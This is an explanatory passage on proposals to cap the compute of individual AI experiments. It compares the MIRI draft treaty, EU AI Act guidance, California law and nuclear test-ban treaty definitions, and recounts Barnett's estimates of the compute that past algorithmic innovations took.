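# Compute ceilings on individual experiments as a definition of restricted AI research

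## What is a compute ceiling on experiments, and what would it replace?

A compute ceiling on experiments is a proposed rule for slowing the research that makes artificial intelligence more capable. It would forbid any single experiment from using more than a set amount of computation, but researchers could work on whatever they liked below that amount. The research restrictions drafted so far instead list the kinds of research their drafters consider dangerous and restrict those, however little computation an experiment uses.

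The choice between a number and a list began to matter in practice in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank). Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make all use of computing visible to governments but says almost nothing about how governments would decide which uses to permit. A compute ceiling is one possible way to decide.

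### Compute and algorithmic progress

Compute means the amount of calculation that a piece of AI work uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this count to the distance a car has travelled. Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Treaty drafters often give hardware capacity in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at half precision.

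An AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. The first and usually most expensive stage is pre-training, which uses a very large, general body of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at any point, and anyone who has one can run the model or train it further. Further training of an existing model is called post-training. It has mostly taken far less compute than pre-training, although developers have been spending more and more on it.

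GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took on the order of 10^21 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3×10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had reached roughly 5×10^26 FLOP by late 2025. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed. The same chips would need two years for 10^24 FLOP and a thousand years for 5×10^26.

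Models improve in a fairly regular way as training compute increases. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Developers can also get more out of the same compute by finding a better network design or a better rule for adjusting the parameters, so that a given capability takes less training than it used to. This is called algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a similar figure, equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

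This second source of capability is a problem for a training cap, a limit on the compute that anyone may use to train one model. Suppose governments set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and enforce it perfectly. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a permitted run is equivalent to 3×10^24 FLOP with the original methods after one year and 3^n × 10^24 after n years. Between the fifth and sixth years, it passes 5×10^26, the size of the largest runs of late 2025, without anyone breaking the cap. This estimate is crude. Past progress drew on experiments at companies with plenty of compute, so the trend might not continue under a cap. Progress could also be faster than this if somebody found a different and much more efficient way of building AI.

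A training cap also leaves most of AI companies' research computing unrestricted. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of research and development compute. For reasons like these, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that they would likely need some restrictions on research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

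### Restricting research by what it is about

One of the most detailed drafts of such a restriction comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft international agreement of November 2025 would bind a coalition led by the United States and China. Article VIII of the draft is a content rule, meaning it restricts research by subject or aim.

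Article VIII covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required to develop such systems. It also covers distributed training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, training methods designed to evade the draft's compute thresholds, research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, and improvements in the fabrication and design of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

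The Research Controls division would sort everything on the list into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled research, but their governments would monitor it and open it to the division's review. Nobody could do Banned research, and no party to the agreement could fund, host, teach or publish it. A sister version of the text accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VIII of that version has none of the qualifying adverbs and covers any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use.

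The scope of the restriction then depends heavily on how people interpret the definition. Suppose a hospital group devises a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) for a model that reads X-rays. The X-ray application is unrestricted, but the optimizer might also train a general chatbot better. The division would have to judge whether it would do so "significantly", quite possibly before anyone had tried it. The drafters expect the boundary to move. The division could redraw it, and if delay would pose a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body could do so immediately for thirty days. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions and deliberately leaves open which research the restrictions should cover.

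### The ceiling and the limits it resembles

Algorithmic progress requires compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. A compute ceiling on individual experiments is meant to prevent discoveries that require large experiments, without officials having to decide which ideas are dangerous.

People easily confuse such a ceiling with three other limits. A training cap limits the compute used to train any one model, whether or not its developer is doing research, and treaty drafters usually set it far above the size of an ordinary experiment. A research budget cap limits the total compute an organisation may use for research over a period, such as 10^21 FLOP per month in Barnett's example. A hardware limit restricts the computing power of the chips somebody may own or use, for instance to 5,000 trillion operations per second, or about five H100s.

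The differences are large in practice. Take a laboratory that wants to run a thousand experiments in a month, each of 10^21 FLOP:

- With an experiment ceiling at 10^21 FLOP, it may run all of them.
- With a research budget cap of 10^21 FLOP per month, it may run one.
- With a hardware limit of eight H100s, it gets through about twenty, since eight chips at full speed perform some 2×10^22 FLOP in a month.
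- With a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, it may run all of them, and could also run one experiment a thousand times larger.

Some experiments use very few FLOP. A team with a new way of spreading training over thousands of chips can test it in a few steps, without training a whole model, so a FLOP ceiling would allow the work but a hardware limit would stop it. Either limit works only if officials can tell where one experiment ends and the next begins, which is difficult.

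### The numbers in existing proposals

The MIRI draft sets compute limits in Article IV, in addition to its content rule. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists them as three thresholds, at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

The draft would let anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must first report the run, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve it in writing, on site, and either country's inspectors may refuse. Such a run may use only techniques on a whitelist that the coalition's technical body maintains. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP.

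The prohibition on post-training begins at 10^23 FLOP, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. The drafters chose this rule because, by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had openly released the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but the drafters think governments can stop large modifications.

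The whitelist makes 10^22 FLOP work much like a ceiling on experiments. Under Article IV alone, a team with an unlisted training method may try it at 9×10^21 FLOP without telling anyone, but may not try it at 2×10^22. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* has the same three thresholds but does not resemble a ceiling, because it has no whitelist and lets a developer go ahead if the supervising agency does not respond within thirty days. In both versions the content rule applies at every size, so a line of work that the Research Controls division has classed as Banned is illegal even at 10^18 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to limit both compute and research content because capability comes from scale and from methods, and a limit on one leaves developers free to advance through the other.

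*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give specific numbers. These four are the MIRI draft, the global "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

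| What the limit applies to | Al Ramiah and colleagues | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, prohibited above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Post-training run, prohibited above | none | 10^23 FLOP | none | none |
| Hardware speed, prohibited above | none | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training run, licensed or monitored above | none | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
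| Post-training, licensed or monitored | none | none | if it adds capabilities | none |
| Hardware, licensed or monitored above | none | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6×10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strict limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Part of the reason is that "nobody knows" how high is too high, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges. Every limit in the table applies to training a model or to a stock of hardware, not to research experiments as such. The same is true of Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

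Governments have also written compute thresholds, but they use them to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act has one. So did President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The European rule comes closest to covering research, because it counts compute from all the activities meant to improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. But it counts compute per model, so an experiment that leads to no released model adds nothing to the total.

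None of these laws and drafts defines restricted research by the size of the experiment alone. The MIRI draft has the closest mechanism, a 10^22 threshold with a whitelist, but ties it to a content rule. felipecalerof's scheme is closest in spirit because it would limit research only by compute. It combines a hard cap on the total compute AI companies use for internal research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion. However, it is a research budget cap meant to slow progress through a dangerous period, and governments would loosen or tighten its limits as evidence came in. The scheme appeals to felipecalerof partly because it avoids the political difficulty of telling companies and academics what they may study.

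### Why choose a number, and why choose a list

Under a compute ceiling, a researcher can usually tell in advance whether an experiment is legal by multiplying the speed of the chips by the hours of running time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the general case for regulating by training compute because it is objective, developers can estimate it before they start and authorities can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that numerical caps in treaties prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A ceiling also appeals to people worried about academic freedom because it restricts the use of machines rather than teaching and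 publication, which the MIRI content rule reaches.

Not all of these advantages carry over from training runs to experiments. Regulating a training run's compute is useful because scaling laws relate it to the model's performance, but no comparable law relates an experiment's compute to the value of its findings. The usual example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use. By Barnett's count, all the models its inventors trained for their paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP together, 1/250 of the MIRI draft's free limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the design cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

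A content rule can cover an experiment like that one, and it can leave alone a very large experiment in a harmless field, which a bare compute ceiling would stop. Drafters can write exemptions into a ceiling, as Scher and colleagues do for medical technology and self-driving vehicles in their training limits, but then an official must again judge what the work is about. Scher and colleagues also worry about paradigms other than machine learning, which would probably need far less compute, so a ceiling set for today's methods would miss them.

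However, nobody has yet produced a definition of dangerous research that an outsider could apply. People can honestly disagree about words like "significantly", and a committee under commercial or military pressure would have reason to interpret them loosely. A ceiling is better than a content rule only if an experiment's size tracks its contribution to capability well enough to make up for the cases the ceiling misclassifies. Judging whether it does requires evidence about how much compute past advances took and how reliably small tests predict results in large models.

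### A ceiling alone and a ceiling inside a halt

What a ceiling could achieve also depends on what else governments have restricted, and two settings are worth keeping apart throughout.

Under a ceiling on experiments alone, companies could still train models at 10^26 FLOP and above. Once a company trusted a finding made under the ceiling, it could build that finding into its next large run, which would show whether it works at full scale. Compute would also keep growing. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with roughly threefold a year from better methods. Because the two multiply, better methods account for a little over two-fifths of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. On those figures, a ceiling that stopped algorithmic progress completely would leave more than half of the growth in place.

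A ceiling inside a halt applies while governments have also agreed to stop all training above a training cap, as in the MIRI draft. No one can legally test or exploit a finding at full scale until the halt ends. The ceiling is meant to keep the training cap effective, since every improvement in methods lowers the compute at which a model becomes dangerous and shrinks the cluster of chips that inspectors have to find. Findings from experiments below the ceiling accumulate without appearing in frontier products. Any covert project could use them during the halt, and everyone could use them once it ends.

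The value of the same slowdown therefore depends on whether the ceiling is part of a halt. On its own, a ceiling that slows algorithmic progress by a third would modestly slow one of the two drivers of AI progress. Within a halt that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, it would mean that a permitted run matches the largest runs of late 2025 after about eight and a half years instead of five to six. That would be ample for a five-year halt, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

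## What counts as one experiment?

A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP per experiment requires a definition of "experiment". Researchers seldom learn much from a single training run, so they train a small model many times with something varied, compare the results, discard most of the models and start again. "Experiment" could mean one of those runs, the whole comparison, or the months of work behind a publication, and the compute under these definitions can differ a hundredfold or more.

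Suppose a team wants to know whether a new optimizer is better than an old one. Every optimizer has settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers must choose. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A good optimizer with a bad learning rate can lose to a mediocre one with a good learning rate, so a fair comparison has to try many settings of each. The team therefore trains 200 small models at 10^20 FLOP each, a batch of runs that researchers call a sweep.

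These runs are modest. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts an estimate for large language models of six operations per parameter per token (word fragment) of training text. By that formula, 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s would finish one run in under two hours and the whole sweep in about two weeks.

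### Four possible units

The narrowest definition counts each run as one experiment. Suppose researchers test an optimizer in a sweep of 200 runs, each using 1% of the ceiling. The sweep is legal under this definition, and so would be a sweep of 20,000 such runs. If the ceiling is below 10^23 FLOP, nobody could legally try the optimizer in a model that takes that much compute to train. But the ceiling doesn't limit what researchers can learn by comparing small models.

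Suppose instead that the ceiling applies to the total compute of all runs that test one hypothesis. The sweep uses 2×10^22 FLOP, twice the ceiling, so it is illegal. This rule limits how much evidence a team may gather on one question, but whether the sweep is legal depends on how the team states the question. If the team says that 100 runs test whether the optimizer works on English text and the other 100 test whether it works on computer code, the sweep becomes two legal experiments of exactly 10^22 FLOP each.

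A ceiling on sweeps also penalises careful work. Results vary by chance because each run starts from random parameters, so good researchers repeat every setting several times. The 200 runs might be 40 settings with five repeats of each. A team that skipped the repeats would use 4×10^21 FLOP and stay within the legal limit, but its results would be less reliable.

A broader definition counts all the compute behind one paper or project as one experiment. If the team used 5×10^21 FLOP on pilot runs before the sweep and 8×10^21 on one larger run afterwards to confirm the result, the project total, including the sweep, is 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The team can no longer get under the ceiling by relabelling its hypotheses, and outsiders can often estimate the total because a published paper describes its experiments. The figure of 4×10^19 FLOP for the transformer is a total of this kind. But authors often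 leave failed runs out of their papers, companies do not publish much of their research, and a team can write two papers instead of one. A team also has to know whether a run is legal before starting it, when nobody yet knows which paper it will end up in.

The broadest option is to count all the computing one organisation does in a month as one experiment. Officials would not have to know what any run was for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through companies that rent out computing, observes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single unknown workload. A laboratory that used less than 10^22 FLOP in March cannot have run an experiment above 10^22 in March, however "experiment" is defined. A larger total doesn't show whether the laboratory ran a forbidden experiment, since it could come from one large run or a hundred small ones. The 200-run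 sweep would be illegal if the team finished it within one month, but legal if the team spread it over three months and its organisation did nothing else. An institute with a thousand researchers would get the same allowance as a group of three. This definition would also turn the ceiling into a cap on each organisation's total monthly compute, which is a different policy from limiting individual experiments.

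The units give more clearly different answers in two further cases. In the first, a team stops a run of 1.6×10^22 FLOP, well above the ceiling, halfway through on the last day of the month, saves a checkpoint, and resumes the next morning. If the checkpoint includes the optimizer's internal state, the finished model is as good as if the run had never stopped. Developers routinely save and resume because chips fail during long runs. In the second case, one laboratory trains the first half and sends the checkpoint to another, which trains the second half.

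| Unit | 200 runs of 10^20 FLOP in one month | Run of 1.6×10^22 FLOP, stopped and resumed the next month | The same run, half at each of two laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous job on the computers | legal | legal | legal |
| One model, with all the training in its history | legal | illegal | illegal, if records travel with the checkpoint |
| All runs that test one hypothesis | illegal | illegal | illegal, if officials look across both laboratories |
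| All runs behind one paper or project | illegal | illegal | illegal, if it is a joint project |
| Everything one organisation does in a month | illegal | legal | legal |

The first two rows both define "a single run", one by job and the other by model. If the law counts jobs, anybody can stay under the ceiling by stopping a job and continuing the training in a new one. The obvious fix is to add up all the training in the model's history. For an existing frontier model, that history alone would exceed any ceiling under discussion, so drafters need a separate rule for compute used before the experiment began. The organisation's monthly total is the broadest unit in the table, but it misses both divided runs because training can continue into another month or at another company.

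The right unit depends on the ceiling's purpose. Some supporters may want to stop researchers from seeing how an idea behaves in a large model. The right unit is then the single run, with its history, and 200 small runs don't evade the ceiling, because together they give no direct evidence about a model that takes 2×10^22 FLOP to train. Others may want to limit how much researchers find out. In that case 200 runs matter more than one, and the ceiling has to cover sweeps or something larger. These aims are easy to confuse, and a drafter who leaves the unit vague will probably satisfy neither.

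### The definition of a training run in the MIRI draft

The most careful definition so far is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), although it defines a training run rather than an experiment. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based methods (which repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces error) or by other search or learning methods. The examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters".

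The 200-run sweep is a hyperparameter search that updates parameters. If officials treat the whole search as one process, it is a training run of 2×10^22 FLOP. The team would then need the inspectors' approval and could use only whitelisted techniques, which exclude a new optimizer. But the definition also refers to "an AI's parameters", in the singular, and the sweep trains 200 separate AIs. If each is its own training run, each uses a hundredth of the compute that triggers reporting, and the team doesn't have to report any of them. On that reading, the phrase about searches only clarifies that training done during a search still counts as training.

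The wording fits the first reading better, since the drafters list a search alongside pre-training as a single example of a process. But they do not say how many runs make a search "large-scale". The condition about updating parameters excludes little. It would exclude a search over prompts or over settings for running a finished model, but every search over training settings updates parameters inside each run. In some searches, the software periodically copies the parameters of the best models into the worst ones and continues training. Those runs share a history, so it is hard to see how anyone could count them separately.

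It is even less clear how to count a run that is stopped and resumed. Article II treats post-training as a separate training run, and neither Article II nor Article IV specifies whether the compute of successive runs on one model adds up. A developer could pre-train a model with 9×10^21 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 9×10^21, and argue that both runs were legal without being reported. Article V does bar countries from breaking up a chip cluster to escape monitoring, and bars owners of small unmonitored stocks from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. A similar rule for compute split across runs would close part of the gap.

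If an experiment means a training run in this sense, much research does not count as an experiment. A team that uses 10^23 FLOP to run existing models, whether to study how they reason or to produce synthetic data, updates no parameters, so its compute under the definition is zero.

The drafters also had to decide what one operation is. Chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers, and an H100 gets through about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count the operations actually performed, count the equivalent at 16 bits, and take whichever is higher. If the conversion follows the length of the numbers, as their measure of chip performance does, the rule works like this:

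- 8×10^21 operations on 8-bit numbers are equivalent to 4×10^21 at 16 bits, and count as 8×10^21.
- 8×10^21 operations on 32-bit numbers are equivalent to 1.6×10^22 at 16 bits, and count as 1.6×10^22.

Developers therefore gain nothing by choosing shorter numbers and are penalized for longer ones. The European Commission instead tells providers to count all operations equally regardless of format, and under its rule the 32-bit run would stay below a ceiling of 10^22. Format also matters to inspectors if they estimate compute from how long chips have run. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed perform about 5×10^21 operations in a week with 16-bit numbers and 10^22 with 8-bit numbers.

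### How existing rules add up compute

Laws that use compute thresholds already contain rules for adding up compute, but there is no common standard for a drafter to borrow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run and omit the test runs before it. The laws count more than the final run, but they total only the compute that went into a particular model, whereas a research ceiling has to count a lot of compute that never goes into any model.

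The European guidelines give the clearest account of what counts toward a model's compute total under the AI Act. If two laboratories train separate models and merge them by averaging their parameters, the compute used to train both counts. So does the compute used to train an older model whose parameters served as the starting point. A provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

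The same guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The 200-run sweep is exploratory research of that kind, so a company could use 2×10^22 FLOP on it, or 2×10^25, apply the winning settings to its next model, and add nothing to that model's total. Although the company arguably needed all 200 runs to find the best settings, just as it needed all 100 samples, the exclusion is sensible for the Commission, which wants to know how capable a particular model is likely to be. The same exclusion would defeat a ceiling on experiments, which exists to limit the lessons humans learn from them.

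*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which makes large developers publish safety frameworks, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". This covers a run that a team stops and resumes. It also seems to cover a run that one laboratory starts and another finishes, because the second developer has to include the original training. The definition does not mention sweeps. The law does group companies under common control to decide whether a developer's revenue is large enough for the strictest duties. A ceiling could use the same test to stop a company from dividing an experiment among its subsidiaries, though it would still treat two independent laboratories as separate.

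*Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the ground that no information from them goes explicitly into the final one. This would exclude almost every run in a sweep. Even for ordinary thresholds, it gives developers a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as discarded. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, propose a more cautious default, in which all compute that directly updates a deployed model's parameters counts unless there is a specific reason to exclude it. This default still covers only deployed models. A rule suited to research would have to count the entire development process, including failures, perhaps leaving out only the compute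 behind resources that other people had already published openly. It would also have to treat formal partners as one developer.

Counting the compute in a model's history still leaves a gap when developers use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that current policies typically count only the student's run. The European guidelines explicitly exclude the teacher's training. Under a ceiling with the same rule, a team could legally train a teacher with 9×10^21 FLOP and a student with another 9×10^21, even though the student depends on the compute from both runs.

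It can also be hard to say when a modified model becomes a new one, and Erben and colleagues remark that frequent updates make this increasingly difficult. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a numerical threshold for deciding who is legally responsible. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the same threshold were used to separate one experiment from another, developers could stay under it by splitting up their work. Three extensions of 30% each would all fall below a third, but together they would nearly double the total compute.

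The Commission also allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30%. That is tolerable when crossing a threshold only means extra paperwork. With a ceiling, a team that honestly reports 9×10^21 FLOP might have used 1.17×10^22, which is a violation, so the law would have to specify who is responsible for the error.

### How nuclear treaties defined a test

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The United States or the Soviet Union could have tried to evade the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty by firing two 100-kiloton devices side by side at the same moment and calling them two tests.

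The treaty's verification protocol defines a test as either a single explosion or two or more explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a total of 0.1 seconds. The yield of the test is the sum of their yields. The two 100-kiloton devices, fired together, are therefore one test of 200 kilotons and a violation, but if they are fired a full second apart, they are two legal tests. The protocol with this definition dates from 1990, sixteen years after the signing of the treaty that set the limit. The two countries first had to agree on a verification system and carried out joint experiments in measuring yields, and ratification followed only in December 1990 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

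The negotiators also needed a rule for explosions with civilian uses, such as digging canals. They could not exempt these by purpose because, as the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* explains, weapons and peaceful nuclear explosives use essentially the same technology. Article VIII of the MIRI draft has the same problem when someone develops an optimizer for X-rays. The two governments settled on a companion agreement, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), which set the same limit of 150 kilotons for each explosion and a second limit for groups of explosions.

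Under that treaty, explosions form a group if no more than five seconds separate each one from the next, and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometres can connect all their locations. The links form a chain, so ten charges in a row, 30 kilometres apart and fired at four-second intervals, are a single group 270 kilometres long. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country can identify and measure every explosion in it. No group may exceed 1.5 megatons, ten times the limit for one explosion. For a group above 150 kilotons, the other country may set up a local network of seismometers to count the explosions. The country carrying out the project must announce it at least 180 days before starting to place the explosives, and must later supply the number of charges, the yield of each, and the intervals between them to a tenth of a second. A joint commission deals with ambiguous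 cases.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, so it doesn't need a rule for deciding whether two explosions count as one test. Rules that ban research by its content have the same advantage, because a banned line of research is illegal no matter how many runs it is split into.

### Time, place, intent and shared code

Distance and time work well for defining a single explosion because an explosion happens at one place and one instant, and foreign seismometers can record both. Splitting a test also defeats its purpose, since an engineer who wants to know whether a 500-kiloton warhead works learns very little from five 100-kiloton explosions. A computation, however, can be split with almost no loss. The team can do its 200 runs in two weeks or over two years, in one building or in ten countries, and get the same table of errors.

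Drafters could still choose a time window and add up related runs within, say, a month. The team would then do 100 runs in one month and 100 in the next. That delay might hurt a company racing its competitors, but it would matter little during a halt that lasts for years. A longer window catches more patient teams, but it also combines more work that is barely related, until it covers nearly everything a research group does.

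Defining an experiment by where it runs works somewhat better for one large run than for a sweep. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same location, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to perform workloads together. Chips that train a single large model usually have to exchange data constantly, so they tend to meet at least one of these conditions. The runs in a sweep don't have to communicate, so each can use a separate machine, and the researchers need only a few numbers from each one at the end.

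Intent is closer to what makes 200 runs a single experiment, because the team is using them all to answer the same question. Other laws already rely on intent. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime. A compute ceiling could similarly forbid splitting an experiment to stay under it. It could also require teams to register the question, the settings and the planned compute before they begin, as the 1976 treaty does for groups of explosions.

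A rule against splitting an experiment into smaller runs to evade the compute ceiling would probably work best on large companies, which keep records and employ many people who might report a violation. But honest researchers also change their plans partway through. Each result suggests the next run, and after two hundred runs a team may be asking a question it had not thought of at the start. Prosecutors would find it hard to tell this apart from a plan to evade the ceiling.

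Shared code leaves more evidence than researchers' intentions do. Researchers usually launch a sweep from one program, and its runs differ in a few lines of a settings file. An auditor could therefore group runs that use the same code and data and differ only in their settings. The difficulty is deciding how similar the code must be. Everyone in a company may build on the same underlying code, so a loose standard would merge the whole company's research into one experiment, while a strict one would let a team avoid the ceiling by rewriting part of the program between batches. A ceiling on sweeps would also require the auditor to read the code of runs at 10^20 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues leave free of any oversight.

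A law could copy the two limits of the 1976 treaty. It might allow 10^22 FLOP for any single run, including all the model's earlier training, and 10^23 FLOP for a registered group of runs, provided that logs let inspectors identify and measure each run. The 200-run sweep would be legal, but a sweep of 1,100 such runs would not. Seismometers can detect an unannounced group of explosions, but nothing comparable exists for a sweep on scattered machines. The group limit would therefore mainly bind teams that registered their sweeps honestly, and everyone else would in effect face only the limit on single runs.

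## How much compute did past advances need?

Most of the evidence on how much compute discoveries take comes from Barnett, a researcher at MIRI. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each one took. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a rule that no one may use more than eight H100s.

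MIRI calls Barnett's study, a short workshop paper from July 2025, "some initial work". The study's conclusion suits MIRI, whose treaty draft pairs compute thresholds with a content rule. But Barnett published his estimate for every innovation, so anyone can redo the count under different assumptions.

### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett started with the technical reports on five models, the three generations of Llama and DeepSeek's V2 and V3, because their developers describe their methods in unusual detail. For each method the reports cite, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used to train every model in that paper. He included ablations, which are comparison runs in which researchers remove or change one component to see whether it matters. Where the paper named the hardware, he also recorded its combined speed. For example, the transformer's inventors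 trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

The totals vary widely. The transformer took 4×10^19 FLOP. Grouped-query attention, which makes a trained model more efficient to run by letting parts of it share some of their calculations, took 1.9×10^21, nearly fifty times as much. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each point in a text instead of only the next one, had the highest total at 3.9×10^23, nearly ten thousand times the transformer's.

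Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of these are better ways of computing the same result, such as methods for dividing a model among many chips. Engineers can therefore test such a method in a few training steps, but they may need many chips. One of the nine, a 2021 method for splitting up training, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

### A recount at three ceilings

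Of the 36 entries in Barnett's catalogue, 24 fall below the MIRI draft's lowest threshold of 10^22 FLOP, 29 below 10^23 and all 36 below 10^24. Eighteen fall below 10^21, roughly the compute of GPT-2, which matches the half that Barnett reports. Two ideas appear twice because he lists both the original paper and a later test by DeepSeek. If each idea counts once, at its lower estimate, 24 of the 34 ideas fall below 10^22, 28 below 10^23 and all 34 below 10^24.

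The result for hardware is less certain. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 entries, 13 of which used less computing power than eight H100s can supply. The 13 entries without hardware figures are not a random sample, since ten of them took more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s would need about five months at full speed to perform 10^23 FLOP, so a team under the hardware limit could have developed some of these methods, but slowly.

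Barnett assessed the limits on FLOP and hardware separately, and they stop mostly different work. Six of the nine innovations with negligible FLOP used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware, so only the hardware limit stops them. With a cap of 10^21 FLOP and a limit of eight H100s together, only ten entries clearly fall within both limits, or eleven if one without a hardware figure also qualifies, which is under a third of the catalogue. Such a hardware limit would also be a drastic policy because it would end nearly all large-scale training.

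### Totals and single runs

These figures are all totals for a publication. Barnett says his count shows what would remain if regulators limited "training runs", but he compares the cap with the sum of every run in the paper. A ceiling on single runs would therefore have blocked less than the recount suggests. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token makes it possible to check how much less for some of the high-compute entries.

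Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *FP8-LM* how to train language models with 8-bit numbers. They trained models of four sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each once with their method and once with the usual 16-bit numbers. The eight runs used 1.08×10^23 FLOP in total, which is exactly Barnett's figure. The argument rests mostly on the pairs with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each pair, the two runs had almost identical error curves and very similar test scores, and none of these four runs exceeded 8×10^21 FLOP. Only the two runs of the largest model would have broken a ceiling of 10^22.

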